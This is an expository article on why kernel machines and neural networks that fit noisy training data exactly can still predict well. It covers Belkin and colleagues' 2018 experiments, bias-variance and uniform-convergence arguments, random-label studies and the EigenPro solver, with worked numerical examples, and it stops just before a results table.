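# Interpolation in neural networks and kernel machines: the 2018 evidence and later tests of it

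## What is a kernel machine, and what does it mean to interpolate data?

Kernel machines are a family of prediction methods that are older and mathematically simpler than deep neural networks. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) reported that kernel machines predict well on new data even after they have fitted their training data exactly. This held even when the researchers replaced a large share of the training labels with random ones, so that the machines fitted wrong labels as well as right ones. Other researchers had already published similar findings about deep networks, and the paper's first point was that the behaviour is not unique to them.

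### Training error, test error and noise

Supervised learning starts from a list of examples, each an input x with a label y. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the label +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A training procedure uses the list to produce a function f, and the goal is for f to predict labels accurately for inputs outside the list. Researchers usually assume that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which cannot be observed directly.

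Two measures of f's error are common. Classification error is the share of examples where the sign of f(x) disagrees with the label, and squared error is the average of (f(x) − y)². Computing either on the training examples gives the training error. Computing it on examples held back from training gives the test error, which estimates the error on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new data and the training error.

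Some error is unavoidable, because two inputs can look alike but have different labels, or the person who labelled the photographs may have made mistakes. Randomness in the labels that can't be predicted from the inputs is called label noise, and the Bayes risk is the lowest error that any predictor could reach despite it. Experimenters can also add noise on purpose. Suppose that in a two-class problem the input fully determines the label, and an experimenter picks a fraction q of the examples and resets each of their labels by a coin flip. On average, half the flips give the original label, so a fraction q/2 of all the labels end up wrong. Belkin (2021) shows in *Fit without fear* that if the test data contain the same noise, the Bayes risk is q/2. At q = 0.8, even the best possible predictor is wrong 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

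Belkin and colleagues call a classifier "interpolated" if its squared error on the training set is zero or close to it, and "overfitted" if its classification error there is zero. Every interpolated classifier is overfitted, but an overfitted one need not be interpolated. For example, if f(x) = 0.2 for a training example labelled +1, the sign is right, so the example adds nothing to the classification error, but it adds 0.64 to the sum of squared errors. An overfitted classifier in this technical sense may predict very well, although the word is usually a criticism.

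### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function K(x, z) that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The 2018 experiments used two of them:

Gaussian kernel: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)

Laplace kernel: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / σ)

Here ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the inputs, and the width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Conventions for the width differ, so values of σ are not always comparable between papers. Both kernels equal 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart. They differ most near distance zero. With σ = 1, two inputs 0.1 apart have a Gaussian similarity of 0.995 and a Laplace similarity of 0.905. The Gaussian has a flat, rounded top, while the Laplace comes to a sharp point where it has no derivative. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert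 Spaces*, place both in the Matérn family of kernels, which has a smoothness parameter. The Laplace kernel has smoothness ½, and the Gaussian is the limit as smoothness goes to infinity.

A similarity score K is a kernel only if the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, whatever the inputs xᵢ and coefficients cᵢ. This condition, called positive definiteness, allows such a sum to serve as a squared length.

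A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. One way to picture it is to put a bump on each training point, stretch it by the weight αᵢ (a negative weight turns it upside down) and add up all the bumps. The kernel stays as it is during training, which only has to find the weights.

Fitting the data exactly means f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example. That is n linear equations in n unknown weights. Collect the similarities between training inputs in the kernel matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j is K(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the equations become Kα = y, with the solution

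α = K⁻¹y.

For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, the inverse exists whenever the training inputs are all different. An exact fit is impossible only if the same input appears twice with different labels. Otherwise, these kernel machines can fit any labels, even random ones, so an exact fit is not evidence that the labels follow a pattern. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, so doubling the data requires about eight times as much computation. For large datasets, people solve the equations iteratively instead.

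### A worked example with two points

Take two training inputs on a line, x₁ = 0 with label +1 and x₂ = 1 with label −1, and the Laplace kernel with σ = 1. The similarity of the two points is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, and the equations are

α₁ + 0.368 α₂ = 1

0.368 α₁ + α₂ = −1.

By symmetry α₂ = −α₁, so α₁(1 − e⁻¹) = 1 and the weights are ±1/(1 − e⁻¹) ≈ ±1.58. They exceed 1 in size because, at each bump's peak, the other bump partly cancels it.

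Halfway between the points, the two bumps have equal height and opposite signs, so f(0.5) = 0. Between the points, the function stays close to a straight line from +1 to −1. At x = 0.25, for example, it is about 0.48, and the line would give 0.5. Outside the interval, the kernel machine's predictions decay toward zero, and at x = 3 the function is only −0.14.

### The smallest norm among all exact fits

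Infinitely many other functions pass through those two points. The kernel machine is the one with the smallest norm, a measure of size defined by the kernel.

Every kernel has its own space of functions, made up of all weighted sums of its bumps, centred anywhere, together with the limits of such sums. Mathematicians call it the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The size of a function in this space is its RKHS norm, and for a kernel machine the formula is short:

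‖f‖² = αᵀKα = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

When f fits the data exactly, Kα equals y, so the squared norm is the sum of αᵢyᵢ. In the example, this is 1.58 + 1.58 ≈ 3.16. If both labels were +1, the weights would be 0.73 each and the squared norm would be 1.46. Fitting neighbouring points requires a larger norm when their labels disagree, which matters a good deal once some labels are wrong.

The norm is large when a function takes large values or is rough. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, show that when the number of input dimensions is odd, the Laplace kernel's norm adds up the sizes of the function and its derivatives, apart from a constant factor. On a line with σ = 1, the squared norm is half the integral of f(x)² + f′(x)². For the two-point function, the two decaying tails contribute 1 and the descent from +1 to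 −1 contributes 2.16, which gives the same total of 3.16. The Gaussian kernel requires much more smoothness. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that every function in its space has derivatives of every order.

The function with coefficients α = K⁻¹y has the smallest norm of all functions in the RKHS that fit the data exactly, so it is called the minimum-norm interpolant.

1. Take any function h in the space that fits the data. Split it into a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, plus a remainder r at right angles to all of those bumps.
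2. In an RKHS, the inner product of a function with the bump centred on xᵢ equals the value of the function at xᵢ. (This is the "reproducing" property in the name.) Since r is at right angles to every training bump, r is zero at every training point.
3. So the weighted sum already fits the data without r. By Pythagoras, ‖h‖² is the squared norm of the weighted sum plus ‖r‖², and dropping r can only make the norm smaller.
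4. Only one weighted sum of training bumps fits the data, because Kα = y has only one solution.

Suppose a function fits both points of the example but also takes the value +1 at the midpoint. The smallest squared norm of any such function is 5.33, compared with 3.16 for the interpolant that crosses zero there. Both functions have zero training error, so the choice between them depends on the preference for a small norm, which favors the interpolant that crosses zero. This preference is an example of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a method settle on one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Belkin and colleagues thought that the good predictions in their experiments came from this bias, but they conceded that they did not yet understand how.

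### Why gradient descent finds the same function

Gradient descent is the standard step-by-step way to reduce training error. Start somewhere, work out the direction in which the error falls fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat. For a kernel machine with squared error, one step of size η is

f ← f + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, ·),

where K(xᵢ, ·) is the bump centred on xᵢ. Each training point adds a copy of its own bump in proportion to how far off the current prediction is.

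This update contains no norm term, but the procedure ends at the minimum-norm interpolant if it starts from f = 0. Belkin explains that the zero function is a weighted sum of training bumps with all weights zero, and every update adds more training bumps, so f remains a weighted sum of them. If the training error goes to zero, the limit must be the only such sum that fits the data. If the initial function instead has a component at right angles to the training bumps, no update changes that component, and the procedure converges to an exact fit with a larger norm.

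In the two-point example with η = 1, the weights are ±1 and f(0) = 0.63 after the first step, ±1.37 and 0.86 after the second, and ±1.57 and 0.99 after the fifth.

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, so each step takes far less computation. One full pass through the training set is called an epoch. The argument about training bumps applies unchanged to SGD. The random batches do not prevent SGD from converging, because at an exact fit every example has zero error, so every batch gives a step of zero.

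### In what sense a kernel machine is a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers together, usually by SGD. Because the output depends nonlinearly on the weights, there is no formula like K⁻¹y for the result of training. Belkin and colleagues noted that deep networks had no counterpart to the theorem that determines the minimum-norm solution of a kernel machine.

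A kernel machine fits this template with two layers. The first layer has one unit per training example, and unit i computes K(xᵢ, x). The second layer multiplies these outputs by the weights αᵢ and adds them up. Training changes only the second layer, so the problem stays linear and has an exact solution.

Another version of the correspondence looks more like an ordinary network. The first layer has m units with random weights, and each unit computes a sine or cosine of its weighted input. Training changes only the output weights. As Belkin recounts, when m grows, the exact fit with the smallest output weights approaches the minimum-norm interpolant of the Gaussian kernel.

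Either way, the description of the input that reaches the last layer is settled before any label comes into play. An ordinary network can change that description as it trains, and this is the main reason for caution in carrying results over from kernels to networks. (Certain extremely wide networks do behave like kernel machines, with a kernel known as the neural tangent kernel.)

### Ridge regularisation and early stopping

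The usual textbook advice for kernel machines was to accept some training error in exchange for a smoother function, because an exact fit to noisy labels reproduces the noise. This is called regularisation, and two forms of it come up throughout the literature on interpolation.

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty on the norm. The training procedure minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the price of a large norm. The solution is again a kernel machine, now with weights α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero the penalty fades and the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, so interpolation is the limiting case of ridge regression with the regularisation taken away. In the two-point example with λ = 0.5, the weights drop from ±1.58 to ±0.61 and the fitted values from ±1 to ±0.39. The signs are still right, so this classifier is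 overfitted in the 2018 sense although it is nowhere near interpolating.

Early stopping halts gradient descent before the training error reaches zero. This has a similar effect to adding a penalty, because a function that starts at zero takes time to grow large and rough. In the example, stopping after the first step leaves f(0) at 0.63.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made the comparison exact for least-squares regression with infinitely small steps. Both methods break the labels down into basic patterns, and each pattern has a strength s, which for a kernel machine is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n. Ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of a pattern. Gradient descent run for a time t keeps 1 − e⁻ᵗˢ. With two training points there are only two basic patterns, one where the labels agree and one where they are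 opposite. Setting λ = 0.5 and t = 1/λ = 2 gives these fractions:

| Pattern of labels | Strength s | Kept by ridge | Kept by early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (+1, +1) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Opposite (+1, −1) | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Early stopping and ridge regression both shrink the disagreement between neighbours more than the agreement, which is the reason to use them on noisy data, where a wrong label will often disagree with the correct labels around it. They don't shrink by identical fractions, but they perform similarly. Ali and colleagues proved that with t = 1/λ, the risk of early stopping (its expected squared error in estimating the true coefficients) is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. For kernel machines, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) had already found in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* that gradient descent and ridge regression follow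 very similar paths, and gave a theoretical explanation.

Belkin and colleagues distinguish regularisation from inductive bias, which many authors use interchangeably. Regularisation changes the output on the training data. In the example, ridge moves f(0) from 1 to 0.39. The inductive bias, here a preference for a small norm, leaves f(0) at exactly 1 and affects only the values between and beyond the training points, such as the zero at the midpoint. A model that interpolates has no regularisation in this sense, so if it still predicts well on noisy data, the reason must be how it fills the gaps between the training points.

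## Why were models that fit noisy data exactly expected to predict badly?

Two arguments supported the textbook advice against exact fits. The first divides prediction error into parts and describes how each changes as a model becomes more flexible. The second concerns how misleading the training error can be when a procedure picks its function from a large set. Belkin quotes a popular statistics textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". He also quotes another book that dismisses a procedure simply because its output might interpolate the data.

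### The bias–variance decomposition

Suppose that each label is y = g(x) + ε, where g(x) is the average label at input x and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². A training set D is a random sample, so a different sample would have produced a different predictor f_D. Write f̄(x) for the prediction at x averaged over all the training sets of a given size that one might have drawn. The expected squared error at x is then

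E[(y − f_D(x))²] = σ² + (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²].

The first term is the noise in the new label, which no predictor can remove. The second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over training sets. The third is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another.

The formula follows from writing y − f_D(x) as the sum of y − g(x), g(x) − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − f_D(x), squaring that sum and taking the average. The cross terms vanish because the noise in the new label has mean zero and is independent of the training set, and because f̄(x) is by definition the average of f_D(x).

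The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, predicts the average label of the k training inputs closest to x, and a smaller k makes it more flexible. If the training inputs are the integers, g(x) = x² and σ² = 1, then with k = 3 the method predicts a fresh label at x = 0 by averaging the labels at −1, 0 and 1. The average of g at those inputs is 2/3, but g(0) = 0, so the squared bias is (2/3)² ≈ 0.44. Averaging three noisy labels reduces the variance from 1 to 1/3.

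| Neighbours averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.2 |

With one neighbour, the method interpolates, meaning that it returns each training input's own label, noise included. With five, it smooths away the shape of g. The best number of neighbours lies in between, so a plot of test error against flexibility is U-shaped.

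In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied the bias/variance trade-off to neural networks, writing that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They measured bias and variance by training models on 100 independent samples of 100 points each. The task was to tell whether a point lay above or below a wavy line. When a point's position fully determined its class, a nearest-neighbour classifier worked best with two or three neighbours. When the researchers made the classes overlap at random, the best number rose to eight or nine. For neural networks, 15 hidden units worked best on the clean task and one worked best on the noisy task. Noisy labels therefore seemed to call for a simpler model, with more neighbours or fewer hidden units, and an interpolating model is near the opposite extreme.

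### What the decomposition leaves open

The formula above is an identity that holds for any predictor with finite squared error, including one that interpolates. It does not by itself imply a U-shaped curve, which also requires that variance keeps growing as a model becomes more complex and that this growth eventually outweighs the reduction in bias. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) reviewed the evidence and found clear trade-offs for nearest neighbours, kernel regression, splines and decision trees, each with its own measure of complexity. There had always been little evidence of such a trade-off for the width of neural networks.

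Geman and colleagues' own data contained a warning. In a second experiment they trained networks on handwritten digits after flipping a fifth of the pixels, and variance fell again among the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. They put this down to incomplete convergence and to their decision to stop training early, and kept the general claim. Neal measured bias and variance in much wider networks on several image datasets and found that both could fall as width increased. (Test error that falls a second time as a model grows is part of the pattern now known as double descent.)

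The argument also depends on where the error is measured. In the example, the new label came from an input already in the training set. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that much of classical statistics worked in this setting, with the same inputs and freshly drawn labels. The argument against interpolation is conclusive there, because any interpolating model predicts yᵢ at xᵢ, regardless of how it works or how many parameters it has. Its bias is therefore zero, its variance is σ² and its expected squared error is 2σ², twice the lowest possible value.

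This calculation does not apply at new inputs, because an exact fit fixes the predictions only at the training points. At new inputs, a more flexible model can even have higher bias than a simpler one. If the training inputs are still the whole numbers but g(x) = x, the nearest neighbour to x = 0.4 is at 0, so the average prediction from one neighbour is off by 0.4. The two nearest neighbours, at 0 and 1, give an average prediction of 0.5, which is off by only 0.1. Averaging two labels also halves the variance, so the simpler model has both lower bias and lower variance. Curth found the same in a simulation with 100 training points and five input variables, where bias and variance both fell as the number of neighbours, k, went from 1 to 10.

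In Curth's example, the one-neighbour interpolant does worse at new inputs than at old ones. Other interpolants might do better. A function could fit each noisy label with a narrow spike and stay smooth everywhere else, and most new inputs would then fall outside the spikes. The classical intuition comes from functions where the noise at a training point also affects predictions nearby. Whether a particular method produces such functions depends on its inductive bias and can't be determined from the decomposition alone.

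### The argument from uniform convergence

The second argument starts from the fact that a training procedure chooses its function after seeing the data. For one function fixed in advance, the training error is an average over n independent examples, so it will probably be close to the expected error on new data. If the procedure searches through a large class of functions, some of them will fit the training set by luck, and the search will tend to find those. A safe guarantee therefore has to cover every function in the class at once, which is what "uniform" refers to. Belkin gives the typical form:

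generalisation gap ≤ O(√(capacity / n)),

with high probability over the draw of the training set, where capacity measures how rich the class is.

For a finite class of N functions and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between classification error on the training data and on new data is at most √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) for all N functions at once. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.4 percentage points for a single function and 2.3 for a class of a thousand. For a class of 2^10,000 functions, as many as there are ways to put two labels on 10,000 examples, the limit is 59 points, which is useless because guessing is wrong only half the time.

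Infinite classes need another measure of capacity, and the best known is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can fit every possible assignment of two labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the field's central theorem, that a class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. For the class of all Gaussian kernel machines it is infinite, since the class can fit any labels on any number of distinct inputs. The classical guarantees for kernels relied on limiting the RKHS norm, which makes the class smaller.

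The sum of training error and the capacity term follows the same U shape as the class of models grows, because a very small class may contain no good predictor and a very large one has a large capacity term. Vladimir Vapnik, who developed much of this theory, recommended enlarging the class until this sum reaches its minimum, which normally happens well before the class can fit all the training data exactly.

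This argument is weaker than it may look, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. Neal notes that a high limit does not show that the error is high. Showing that would require a lower bound covering the cases that occur in practice. So uniform convergence gave researchers no grounds to trust an interpolating model, but it did not prove that such a model must fail.

### Breiman's question and the case of boosting

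Researchers had for years used some models that went against the advice. Belkin recalls a 1995 note in which the statistician Leo Breiman asked, "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"

Boosting raised the same question more sharply. AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, trains a sequence of simple classifiers, such as decision trees, and combines their votes. It trains each new classifier mainly on the examples that earlier ones most often got wrong. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a letter-recognition dataset. With five trees, the combined classifier made no errors on the training set and had a test error of 8.4 per cent. The added trees therefore had no training errors left to correct, and they made the classifier far more complex by the usual measures. Yet with 1,000 trees, which had more than two million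 nodes in total, the test error fell to 3.1 per cent.

Their explanation was that training error doesn't measure how confident the vote is. When the voting weights are scaled to add up to 1, the margin of an example is the weight behind the correct label minus the weight behind the wrong label with the most weight. If trees with a total weight of 0.7 vote for the right letter and trees with a total weight of 0.2 vote for the runner-up, the margin is 0.5. After five trees, 7.7 per cent of the training examples had margins below 0.5. After 100 trees, none did, although the training error had been zero the whole time.

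Schapire and colleagues turned this into a bound. For two classes and any threshold θ > 0, leaving out a small term for the confidence level,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + O(√(log n · log N / (nθ²))),

where N is the number of possible individual trees. The number of trees in the vote does not appear. The reason is that if most margins are large, one can draw a small committee of trees at random, according to their voting weights, and it will nearly always agree with the full vote. The huge classifier is then close to a simple one, and the ordinary capacity argument works for the simple one.

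The authors conceded that their bounds were too loose for numerical predictions, but the margin account showed how a classifier with zero training error could still have a generalization guarantee. It kept the basic logic of uniform convergence but replaced the size of the whole class with a quantity measured on the training data. This possibility affects how one interprets the network experiments that followed.

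### Networks that fit random labels

Belkin and colleagues compared their own results with the network results in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). Its main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same optimiser settings.

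The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 per training image. Inception and AlexNet, scaled down here for small images, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The fully connected networks lack this structure. The table gives percentage accuracy for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping.

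| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. So, as expected, the random-label networks learned nothing that carried over to new images, yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly.

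Zhang and colleagues report that random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor, and Belkin and colleagues report that they required about three times as many epochs. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the researchers had shuffled in a different order for each image, and images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

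These results are a problem for any bound that depends only on the class of functions. One common measure, Rademacher complexity, is defined as how well a class can fit random ±1 labels on average. If the networks can fit random labels perfectly, it takes its maximum value of about 1, and the resulting bound allows any error rate. When trained on the true labels, Inception and the three-hidden-layer network had similar numbers of parameters, the same training data and the same perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracies differed by 33 percentage points. A formula containing only training error, parameter count and n would have given similar values for both.

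Regularisation helped, but it did not account for the good results either. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet the effect was much larger, from 59.80 per cent with no regularisation to 77.84 per cent with all of it. But even without regularisation the network did far better than guessing, which would score 0.1 per cent. Most of the ImageNet gain came from training on altered copies of the images, which supply information about images as well as constraining the network.

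Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with p, and reached 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing, only as p approached 1. The researchers concluded that the networks captured the signal remaining in the labels while fitting the noise by brute force.

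### The same paper's kernel machines

Zhang and colleagues also tested kernel machines, as the 2018 work later did. They solved Kα = y directly, with a Gaussian kernel and no regularisation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the interpolant had a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with wavelet filters reduced the error to 0.6 per cent. Adding regularisation improved neither result.

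On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian kernel applied to raw pixels had a test error of 46 per cent, slightly better than the fully connected networks in the table. When the researchers preprocessed the images with a convolutional network of 32,000 random, untrained filters, the error fell to 17 per cent, within a few points of unregularised Inception, and regularisation lowered it to 15 per cent. So by 2016 there was already evidence that kernel machines could interpolate without predicting disastrously, and much of the difference between good and bad interpolants seemed to come from how the method represented images.

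The authors doubted that the small norm of these solutions could explain their success. On MNIST, the wavelet step raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the error. The two norms belong to different representations of the data, though, so the comparison is evidence against using the norm to rank kernels. It is weaker evidence about whether the smallest norm is a good choice among the exact fits for a single kernel.

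### Patterns first, noise later

A network's ability to fit random labels doesn't show that it treats real data the same way. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real and random data. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded which examples it classified correctly. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, so some were easy and some hard. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

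They then gave 20 to 80 per cent of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then declined as it fitted the noise. The network learned the shared patterns first. A plausible reason, given in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), is that early in training, correctly labelled examples of a class push the weights in similar directions, while the pushes from wrong labels largely cancel out.

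This partly supports the classical view, because fitting the noise made these networks less accurate and stopping training early would have prevented some of the decline. But Arpit and colleagues also found that on MNIST with noisy examples mixed in, the best held-out accuracy required a larger network than on clean data, whereas the U-shaped curve would suggest a smaller one. They guessed that the extra capacity let the network fit noisy examples without disturbing what it had learned from the rest. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, they saw no relation between network size and accuracy.

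### Why the classical account could survive

The random-label experiments rule out explanations based only on the size of the function class. Many people read them as refuting the classical theory, but they don't rule out margin-type bounds. Such a bound depends on the training data, so it can be useless for a network trained on random labels and informative for the same network trained on true ones. Belkin makes this point about Zhang and colleagues' argument, with the condition that the Bayes risk is small.

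Suppose first that the original CIFAR-10 labels contain almost no noise. Then a perfect predictor would also have almost zero training error, and fitting the data exactly would mean fitting very little noise. Inception's test error is about 14 percentage points higher than its training error. A sufficiently sharp data-dependent bound could in principle account for that gap, and more data could shrink it towards zero, as in the classical picture.

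If 20 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, in both the training and test data, an interpolating classifier has zero training error but at least 20 per cent test error. No valid bound on the gap between the two can therefore shrink to zero, however many training examples there are. A useful bound would have to lie between 20 and 50 per cent, which requires precise constants that such bounds rarely have.

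The partial-corruption experiment came close to this test because its networks fitted labels known to be noisy. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the test errors with the lowest error achievable at each noise level, so readers could not tell how much of the rise in test error was unavoidable. Refuting the expectation that such models predict badly required models that fit noisy labels exactly and still come close to the Bayes risk, on data with a known amount of noise. Belkin and colleagues looked for them among kernel machines.

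## How well did kernel machines that fit their data exactly predict in 2018?

Belkin and colleagues trained Gaussian and Laplace kernel machines on six public datasets until training error was almost zero, measuring test error several times during training. They also computed the exact interpolant for each dataset by solving Kα = y. In most of these runs, test error fell and then stayed roughly level, whereas on the classical view it should have risen again as the machine fit the last of the noise.

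These experiments used the datasets' original labels, so the amount of label noise was unknown. The researchers added noise only in separate experiments.

### The datasets and the kernel widths

Three of the datasets contain images, two contain speech and one contains text.

| Dataset | What the labels record | Examples available | Examples used here | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digit | 60,000 | All | 784 |
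| CIFAR-10 | Object in a small photograph | 50,000 | All | 1,024 |
| SVHN | Digit in a photograph of a house number | 70,000 | 20,000 | 1,024 |
| TIMIT | Speech sound in a snippet of a recording | 1,100,000 | 50,000 | 440 |
| HINT-S | 64 yes-or-no labels for a snippet of noisy speech | 200,000 | 20,000 | 425 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Discussion group of a posted message | 16,000 | All | 100 |

The researchers converted colour images to greyscale, so each CIFAR-10 photograph became a list of 32 × 32 brightness values. They represented each newsgroup message as the sum of ready-made 100-number vectors for its words, which discards word order. When there were more than two classes, they gave the machine one output per class, each with its own set of weights computed from the same kernel matrix.

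The researchers cut down three of the datasets because solving Kα = y directly takes a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable. For the full TIMIT set, the kernel matrix would have about 1.2 trillion entries and take up nearly 10 terabytes at standard precision. Their only machine was a workstation with one graphics processor.

The main setting left to choose was the kernel width σ. They chose it by cross-validation on a small subsample of each dataset, training on part of the subsample with several candidate widths and keeping the one that best predicted the rest. For the image datasets, the chosen width was 5 for the Gaussian kernel and 10 for the Laplace.

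This tuning is not regularisation in the authors' sense, since these kernels can fit the training data exactly at any width, but it does affect predictions between the training points. If σ is tiny compared with the distances between inputs, the bumps barely overlap, and the machine behaves like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, with each prediction depending almost entirely on the closest training point. When Belkin presented the experiments in a talk in April 2018, a listener asked about very small widths. Belkin answered that nearest neighbours would have an error of about 3 per cent on MNIST, so his kernel machines were doing something else. The MNIST result did not depend on a delicate choice of σ, since, he said, halving or doubling the width might raise an error of 1.5 per cent to 1.8.

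### EigenPro, a faster form of gradient descent

Solving the equations directly gives only the final interpolant. To follow the intermediate stages, and to train kernel machines the way people train neural networks, the researchers needed an iterative method. Ordinary gradient descent is very slow with a Gaussian kernel. Ma and Belkin (2017), in *Diving into the shallows*, traced this slowness to the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix.

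Gradient descent reduces the error separately in each of the label patterns given by the eigenvectors of that matrix. One step of size η multiplies the remaining error in pattern i by 1 − ηλᵢ, where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. η must stay below 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, or the procedure diverges. A pattern whose eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller than λ₁ therefore needs on the order of a thousand steps to reduce the error substantially.

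With σ = 1, two training inputs 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.905 under the Laplace kernel and 0.995 under the Gaussian. The relevant eigenvalue of their kernel matrix is 1 plus the similarity when their labels agree and 1 minus the similarity when they disagree.

| Kernel | Eigenvalue, labels agree | Eigenvalue, labels disagree | Ratio | Steps to remove 99% of the error when labels disagree |
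|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.905 | 0.095 | 20 | 90 |
| Gaussian | 1.995 | 0.005 | 400 | 1,840 |

The step size is 1/λ₁ in both rows. Both kernels can fit opposite labels on the two points, but the Gaussian takes about twenty times as long.

The imbalance gets worse with more data. For the Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues shrink almost exponentially. Ma and Belkin illustrated the effect with a function that jumps from −1 to +1, as labels do at the border between two classes. With a kernel very close to the Gaussian, gradient descent approximated this function only slightly better after a million steps than after a hundred. On a subset of 10,000 MNIST digits, they recorded their lowest test error, 2.39 per cent, after 10,240 steps. Each step takes on the order of n² operations, so 10,240 steps take about as much computation as solving the equations directly.

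Their remedy, EigenPro, is SGD with a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each step differently in different directions. It works as follows:

1. Take a sample of the training inputs and compute the k largest eigenvalues of its kernel matrix, their eigenvectors e₁, …, eₖ, and the next eigenvalue λₖ₊₁. The 2018 experiments used a sample of 5,000 and k = 160.
2. Build the preconditioner P = I − Σᵢ (1 − λₖ₊₁/λᵢ) eᵢeᵢᵀ, where the sum runs from 1 to k. It multiplies the part of a step that lies along eᵢ by λₖ₊₁/λᵢ and leaves all other directions alone. The top k patterns now behave as if their eigenvalues were all λₖ₊₁.
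3. Increase the step size. The largest effective eigenvalue has dropped from λ₁ to λₖ₊₁, so the steps can be up to λ₁/λₖ₊₁ times longer, and all the slow patterns speed up by that factor.
4. Start from f = 0. Draw a batch of training examples (256 in the 2018 experiments), compute the usual SGD step, apply P to it and update the function. Repeat with new batches.

With the two points above and k = 1, the preconditioner shrinks the larger eigenvalue to equal the smaller one, so a single step fits both labels.

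The preconditioner P is invertible, so multiplying the equations by it leaves their solution unchanged, and EigenPro still converges to the minimum-norm interpolant. Errors in the estimated eigenvectors slow convergence but don't change the solution. In the 2018 experiments, EigenPro needed 10 to 40 times fewer epochs than ordinary SGD, with about 15 per cent overhead.

### Test error of the exact fits

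The table compares each direct interpolant's test error with the lowest test error that EigenPro reached after 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 epochs. All figures are percentages of test examples misclassified.

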